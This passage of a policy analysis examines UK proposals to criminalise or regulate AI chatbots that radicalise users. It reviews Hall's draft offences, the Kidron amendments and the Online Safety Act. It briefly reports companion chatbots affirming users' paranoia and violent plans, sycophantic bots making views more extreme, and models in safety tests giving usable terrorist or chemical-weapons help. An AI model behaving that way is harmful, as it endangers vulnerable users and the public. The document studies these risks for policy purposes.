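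Allen also describes two violent incidents in 2025 that had no political motive. Alex Taylor, who had a long history of mental illness, believed that OpenAI had murdered a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet, and police shot him dead after he wielded a knife. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, believing that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. His AI companion allegedly fed this paranoia. Both cases are closer to Chail's than to the bombings, and they suggest that the people most at risk may be those losing touch with reality, whatever their politics.

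This supports Allen's most useful distinction, between chatbots built to recruit and ordinary companion chatbots that agree with a user's grievances. Hall's annex focuses mostly on the first kind. Allen found little evidence that terrorists have built one, and pointed out that a user would still have to find it and keep talking to it. He thinks ordinary companions are the more likely danger in the near term. However, his two pieces for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology are essays, with no sample or counts. He says chatbot radicalisation is "exceedingly rare" but far more likely than a film driving a viewer to violence, as *Taxi Driver* did the man who shot Ronald Reagan. That is plausible, but he gives no rates for either.

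### What the safety tests measure

Tech Against Terrorism has run the biggest tests of how AI models respond to terrorists' requests. In a report of July 2026, its researchers sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist use, to 27 models. About 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW. (ICCT's summary gives this as a third of the models, which is a different thing.)

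A larger test in October covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, some of which openly declared a terrorist purpose. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is sensible for bomb-making, where one good answer may be enough. The 60% is a share of models, whereas the earlier 32% is a share of requests, so comparing them does not show that safeguards got worse over the summer. A share of models also gives an obscure system the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

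When the radio station LBC tested four chatbots, Grok explained how to make chemical weapons, while ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude did not. Hall told LBC that he would not underestimate the effect of such easy, anonymous access to such information on modern terrorism. Specialists told the station that knowing how to make a chemical weapon doesn't give a person the skill or intent to use it.

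Chatbot radicalisation concerns intent, which none of these tests measured. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still tell a disturbed young man for weeks that his mission was wise. Sarai gave Chail no technical help in the exchanges Hilliard quoted.

### Experiments on belief

Controlled experiments can show whether a chatbot changes minds, at least on milder subjects. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. However, people preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased.

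The annex briefly mentions that chatbots might also deradicalise extremists. The best evidence for this comes from work on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then discuss it with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

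Conversations with chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked more than 2,700 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. A model with its guardrails removed raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. The standard model, with guardrails, had very similar effects. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead.

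These experiments are the strongest evidence for Hall's concern because they assigned people to different chatbots at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But moving a few points along a scale of belief in a conspiracy theory is a much smaller change than deciding to kill someone, and most people who hold extreme opinions never do anything violent. On the other hand, the experiments involved short conversations with members of the public, while Chail exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he loved, which researchers could not ethically reproduce.

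The main obstacle to using chatbots for deradicalisation is probably getting committed extremists to take part. Study participants will sit through an argument with a chatbot, but an extremist can leave and use one that agrees with him, which is the kind people prefer.

### Telling a cause from a companion

Complete, dated chat logs would be the most useful evidence for settling individual cases. If a chatbot caused someone's radicalisation, the logs should show that the person held ordinary views at the start, that the chatbot introduced or escalated the violent ideas, and that preparations began afterwards. If it only accompanied the process, the ideas and preparations should predate its involvement. By that test, Sarai mainly accompanied a plan Chail already had, though it may have influenced his timing and his nerve. A court would need to establish the order of events in the French teenager's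 case.

Chat logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Lonely people may be more likely both to use companion chatbots and to drift towards extremism, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence that chatbots radicalise people. Researchers need to follow people of similar age, isolation and mental health from before they start using companion chatbots, and compare those who become heavy users with those who do not. Programmes that work with young people at risk of extremism could collect some of this data by asking about chatbot use at the first referral and again later.

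Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s, which might offer a better test. If companion chatbots were drawing many teenagers towards violence, such a ban should reduce the number whom schools and police refer for help. However, teenagers can lie about their age or switch to another app. Terrorism arrests of children, at about 40 a year, are too rare to be a useful measure, because chatbots could be responsible for several of them without visibly changing the total.

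## New offence, regulation or no change: the competing answers

Hall became less sure that Parliament needed to act. In January 2024 he called for new laws based on a few conversations on Character.AI. When he wrote the annex, he still knew of nobody designing chatbots to radicalise people, and concluded there was "little evidence that new laws are needed to address an existing problem".

In the annex, Hall describes other people's argument that AI is one more technology for terrorists to exploit, like vans, and that Parliament should not legislate for "purely theoretical use cases". He calls the argument plausible but does not adopt it, though he was quoted in at least one headline as calling the threat "purely theoretical". Hall himself says that slicker AI propaganda is a "theoretical possibility" and no reason to widen the terrorism offences, so the headline was closer to his view of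 propaganda than to his view of chatbots.

He still gives several reasons for acting early on chatbots. The internet had been changing terrorism for years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. The internet has also exposed a "shoal of susceptible loners", many of them children, who might be easy for a chatbot to influence. And a new law would make clear to technology companies that terrorist chatbots should not be on general release, even if prosecutors rarely used it. As a fallback, he suggests working out now what the law would look like, in case the country ever needs it.

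### A crime of making the tool

Hall's model is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which deals with hacking tools. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying a program with the intention that someone will use it for hacking. It is also an offence to supply a program believing that someone will probably use it that way, or to obtain one to use or pass on. The police can therefore arrest a programmer who has not yet shared his tool. Fraud law works in much the same way, and a bill that fell when the 2024 election was called would have created similar offences for 3D-printed gun templates and for SIM farms, devices that fraudsters use to send texts in bulk.

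A tools-based offence is attractive because prosecutors could ignore the end-user. In the earlier example, where A built a chatbot to praise a banned group and B talked to it, A's crime would be complete once the bot existed, whatever B did with it. Describing the bot is difficult, and Hall works through several versions.

The version closest to section 3A would cover AI designed for committing one of the five documentary offences. Hall objects that such a specific design would be hard to prove. This version would also miss the situation that worries him most, though he doesn't mention this. B commits no documentary offence in a closed loop, so a bot built only for private conversation is not a tool for committing one.

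A second version is based on the words the bot produces. It would criminalise anyone who makes, supplies, possesses or accesses generative AI intending it to generate a statement that encourages terrorism or supports a proscribed organisation. That would cover the closed loop, but Hall rejects it as far too broad. Someone who gets a chatbot to rant like a jihadist for a joke does intend it to produce the rant, even if no sane reader would be encouraged by it. The makers of general models would also be at risk, because English courts can treat a person as intending a result that he knows is virtually certain, whether or not he wants it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be virtually certain that a few will extract terrorist content from its model, just as the developer of a word processor can be virtually certain that a few people will use it to write such content.

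Hall finds a third version "more acceptable". It would apply only to people who make or supply a program *designed* to generate such statements. If they knew about the design, they might be liable if they intended or believed that others would use the program for that purpose. General developers would be safe under this version. Satirists would be at greater risk, because a bot that parodies Osama bin Laden is designed to sound like him. Hall mentions a possible defence of reasonable excuse, which he would have needed for the bin Laden bot he made for his experiment, but he does not draft one.

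Hall eventually abandons this version too. He foresees "immense difficulties" in proving that anyone designed a chatbot to produce terrorism content in the narrow legal sense, because much extremist propaganda falls outside the terrorism offences.

### Why Hall settled on hatred

The offence Hall prefers would cover programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He writes that hatred of Jews, Muslims, Black people and gay people "probably covers the bases for most terrorist propaganda". His formal recommendation is narrower. He asks the government to consider outlawing the creation or possession of programs "designed to stir up racial or religious hatred". He does not explain why this leaves out sexual orientation and supply. The omission of supply is odd because distributing the tool is central to section 3A. If Parliament followed the recommendation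 exactly, the offence would not cover a bot that promoted violence against gay people.

The choice of hatred is consistent with how Hall has treated terrorism law elsewhere. In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terrorism and Protests* (2023), he wrote that terrorism offences should prevent terrorist mischief, not other mischief such as antisemitism. After the Southport murders of July 2024, Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised the government to keep the definition of terrorism unchanged and consider a separate offence for people who plan mass killings without a terrorist motive. Under his AI proposal, someone who built a hate bot would likewise be a criminal, but would not be labelled a terrorist or face the special controls that follow a terrorism conviction.

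If a neo-Nazi trained a model on the Christchurch attacker's writings to persuade teenagers to loathe Muslims, Hall's offence would help prosecutors because nobody would have to decide whether the bot encourages murder or only contempt. But the offence would apply equally to someone who makes a racist chatbot and has no connection with terrorism. There may be a good case for punishing that person, but it would have to rest on the harm that hatred does by itself, which Hall barely discusses.

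The offence Hall recommends would also miss a good deal of terrorism. It would not cover A's bot if, for example, the bot praised a banned dissident republican group and talked only about the British state. It would not cover bots that urged violence against women or on behalf of the environment either, although Scottish prosecutors have brought terrorism cases involving incel and eco-terrorist motives since 2018. Jaswant Singh Chail's case, the only one Hall knew of, would also fall outside the offence, because nobody designed his companion bot, Sarai, to stir up hatred.

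Hatred may not be as easy to prove as Hall hopes, either. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the offences of stirring up racial hatred cover threatening, abusive or insulting material, and it can be enough that hatred was likely to result. For religion and sexual orientation, the material must be threatening and the defendant must have intended to stir up hatred. If Parliament borrowed those definitions, prosecutors would have to show that A designed the bot to produce threatening material about Muslims, which is again a much narrower category than extremist propaganda.

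The bot's replies would be weak evidence of its design, since they depend so much on what users ask. A's instructions to the bot, choice of training material, advertisements and pre-release test conversations would be much better evidence. Experts could also ask A's bot and the model A started from the same neutral questions. If the original model gives a mosque's opening hours and A's bot responds with abuse, A is probably responsible for the difference. On a site like Character.AI, the description the user typed to create the character might be most of the prosecution's case.

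A harder case is someone who strips the guardrails from a general model, publishes it and says he believes in free speech. The model will write whatever it is asked to, including hateful propaganda. Hall thinks such conduct is too remote to criminalise unless the person did it specifically to enable terrorist content. Yet he also expects propagandists to use powerful general models and thinks it unlikely that anyone will build specialised ones. The offence he proposes would therefore be fair to developers, but prosecutors would rarely use it.

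### The case against any new crime

Hall sets out much of the opposing case himself. The people who build AI are usually several steps removed from any attack. Another objection concerns free expression. Parliament has been cautious about treating words as terrorism, and generative AI helps people with poor literacy deal with officials and lets others read material in languages they don't know. Programmers who feared a terrorism charge might move their work abroad, and Hall notes that fear of terrorism law has already hampered humanitarian aid. Many developers live abroad in any case, where British police cannot easily reach them.

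Hall also thinks the law should reserve the stigma of the word "terrorist" for people who deserve it. He points out that Parliament took a different approach to self-driving cars in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moves criminal liability away from the person in the driving seat and puts duties on the companies behind the system.

Hall's main reply is to keep the offence narrow, which is a reasonable answer to the objections about stigma and innovation. Requiring special design would protect cloud providers and the makers of general models, and a hatred offence would avoid the terrorist label. He also suggests that a machine's words may have less intrinsic value than a human's, though he accepts that people can use them to say valuable things.

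Hall says less about enforcement, but concedes that the person responsible might be overseas or impossible to identify, and that anyone running a terrorist bot farm in Britain would probably be guilty of other terrorism offences. The main benefit of a new offence would then be the signal it sends to technology companies, and his choice of a hatred offence weakens that signal. He had argued that *terrorism* legislation would send it, partly through the Online Safety Act, whose definition of terrorism content depends on the terrorism offences. A hatred offence outside terrorism law would not change that definition.

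No prominent lawyer or civil liberties group seems to have campaigned specifically against Hall's proposal. The closest is the Bingham Centre's *Independent Commission on UK Counter Terrorism law, Policy and Practice*, a lawyers' inquiry that was not about AI but found terrorism law too broad and wanted a narrower definition of terrorism. Its concerns would count heavily against Hall's second version, but much less against an offence he deliberately keeps out of terrorism law. The most direct opposition to criminalising chatbots came from ministers, who wanted to regulate them instead.

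### The government's answer

The Home Secretary's reply to Hall in December 2025 was friendly but committed her to very little. In the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), she accepted seven of his ten recommendations in full and two in part. On AI, she agreed that existing law was generally sufficient where someone intends to use the technology for terrorism, but acknowledged "some practical challenges" with developers and other upstream actors. She said her department was already considering legislation as part of its wider AI plans and would include his recommendation in that work. She did not promise a new offence, and the passage on AI mentions neither chatbots nor hatred.

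Parliament was already considering a close precedent in the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained a new offence aimed at AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse. Peers discussed the offence on 2 March 2026 (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). As in Hall's scheme, the crime concerns the tool, so prosecutors do not need to find a user who has made an image with it. The offence is now law and applies to companies as well as individuals, according to *Online Safety* by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

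This shows that ministers are willing to create a tools-based offence for AI, but it is weaker evidence that Hall's version would work. Sexual images of children are illegal for almost anyone to possess, so a tool specially made to produce them has practically no innocent use. But reading or writing hateful text is usually lawful, and a model trained on extremist writing could help a researcher or a content moderator. Hall's offence would therefore depend much more on proof of purpose.

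Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, wanted the criminal law to cover careless companies too. On 2 March she proposed adding a risk-assessment duty to the image-generator offence, but lost by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). On 18 March she proposed a set of chatbot offences. The terrorism offence, printed in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorist offences or real-world violence, or that suggests tactics or targets. Failing to assess the risk beforehand, or to reduce a known risk, would also have been a crime. The maximum sentence would have been five years. Peers backed her by 203 votes to 148, LBC's Danielle de Wolfe reported. The law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*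 (2026) notes that the wider set of amendments also covered content harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide.

Unlike Hall's offence, Kidron's doesn't depend on what the developer intended or designed, so on a literal reading a company could commit it if a general chatbot praised a terrorist attack once. Hall had rejected his own second draft as too broad, even though it required intent. But Kidron's version would have covered an ordinary companion chatbot like Sarai, and the evidence so far suggests that companions are a likelier danger than chatbots built to recruit. She cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings. She also offered to work with ministers on the wording.

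Ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Ofcom had indicated that the Act probably covered AI-generated content already, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but after working with the regulator, ministers concluded that its coverage was "uneven". *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the Act applies to a generative AI service if it counts as a search service or lets users share content with each other. A chatbot that answers only from its own model, with no sharing, is outside the Act, and this is almost exactly Hall's closed loop. The government therefore asked for a power to bring such services under the Act by regulations, and peers agreed by 83 votes to 64 on the same day they voted for Kidron's offences.

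Kidron objected that the government's clause did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and gave parents nobody to complain to. When the bill went back to the Commons in April, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones replied that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law. According to Hansard, she added that it would apply to foreign companies and cover products that Kidron's amendments missed, such as AI toys. Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, told her that nobody regulates aircraft by waiting for one to crash. Jones offered Parliament a progress report on the regulations by the end of 2026.

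In the Lords on 16 April, Kidron called this "process, not action", according to Hansard, and asked peers to insist on her proposed chatbot offences. They refused by 121 votes to 115, and the bill became law on 29 April without the offences. RPC was still describing them as a current proposal in June.

The new power has no effect until ministers make regulations. In May, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* described these as still to come. On 16 November the online safety minister, Murray (2026), announced stronger codes on terrorism and other illegal content in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, but he still described the Act's duties as applying to "user-to-user and search services". Standalone chatbots therefore appear to have remained outside it. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign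 AI firms*, ministers also added a clause to a separate cyber security bill in October, seeking powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

Bringing chatbots into the Act would not automatically close the gap Hall identifies. The power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. If a chatbot's praise for a banned group is not illegal because no person said it, a company covered by the Act could still have no duty to prevent it. Ministers could address this with regulations that treat a chatbot's words as if a person had published them. That would put a duty on companion apps without making anyone guilty of a terrorism offence, and it would deal with the closed loop more directly than Hall's hatred offence.

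Regulation would do little about a person who runs a modified model at home or passes it to friends, because there is no company for Ofcom to fine. Hall's proposed offence would be most useful in these cases.

Regulation also depends on Ofcom getting results. At a hearing in November 2026, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect. That is a short period, and the finding was not about terrorism or chatbots, but it gives some support to Kidron's complaint that ministers were adding duties to a system already slow to enforce existing ones.
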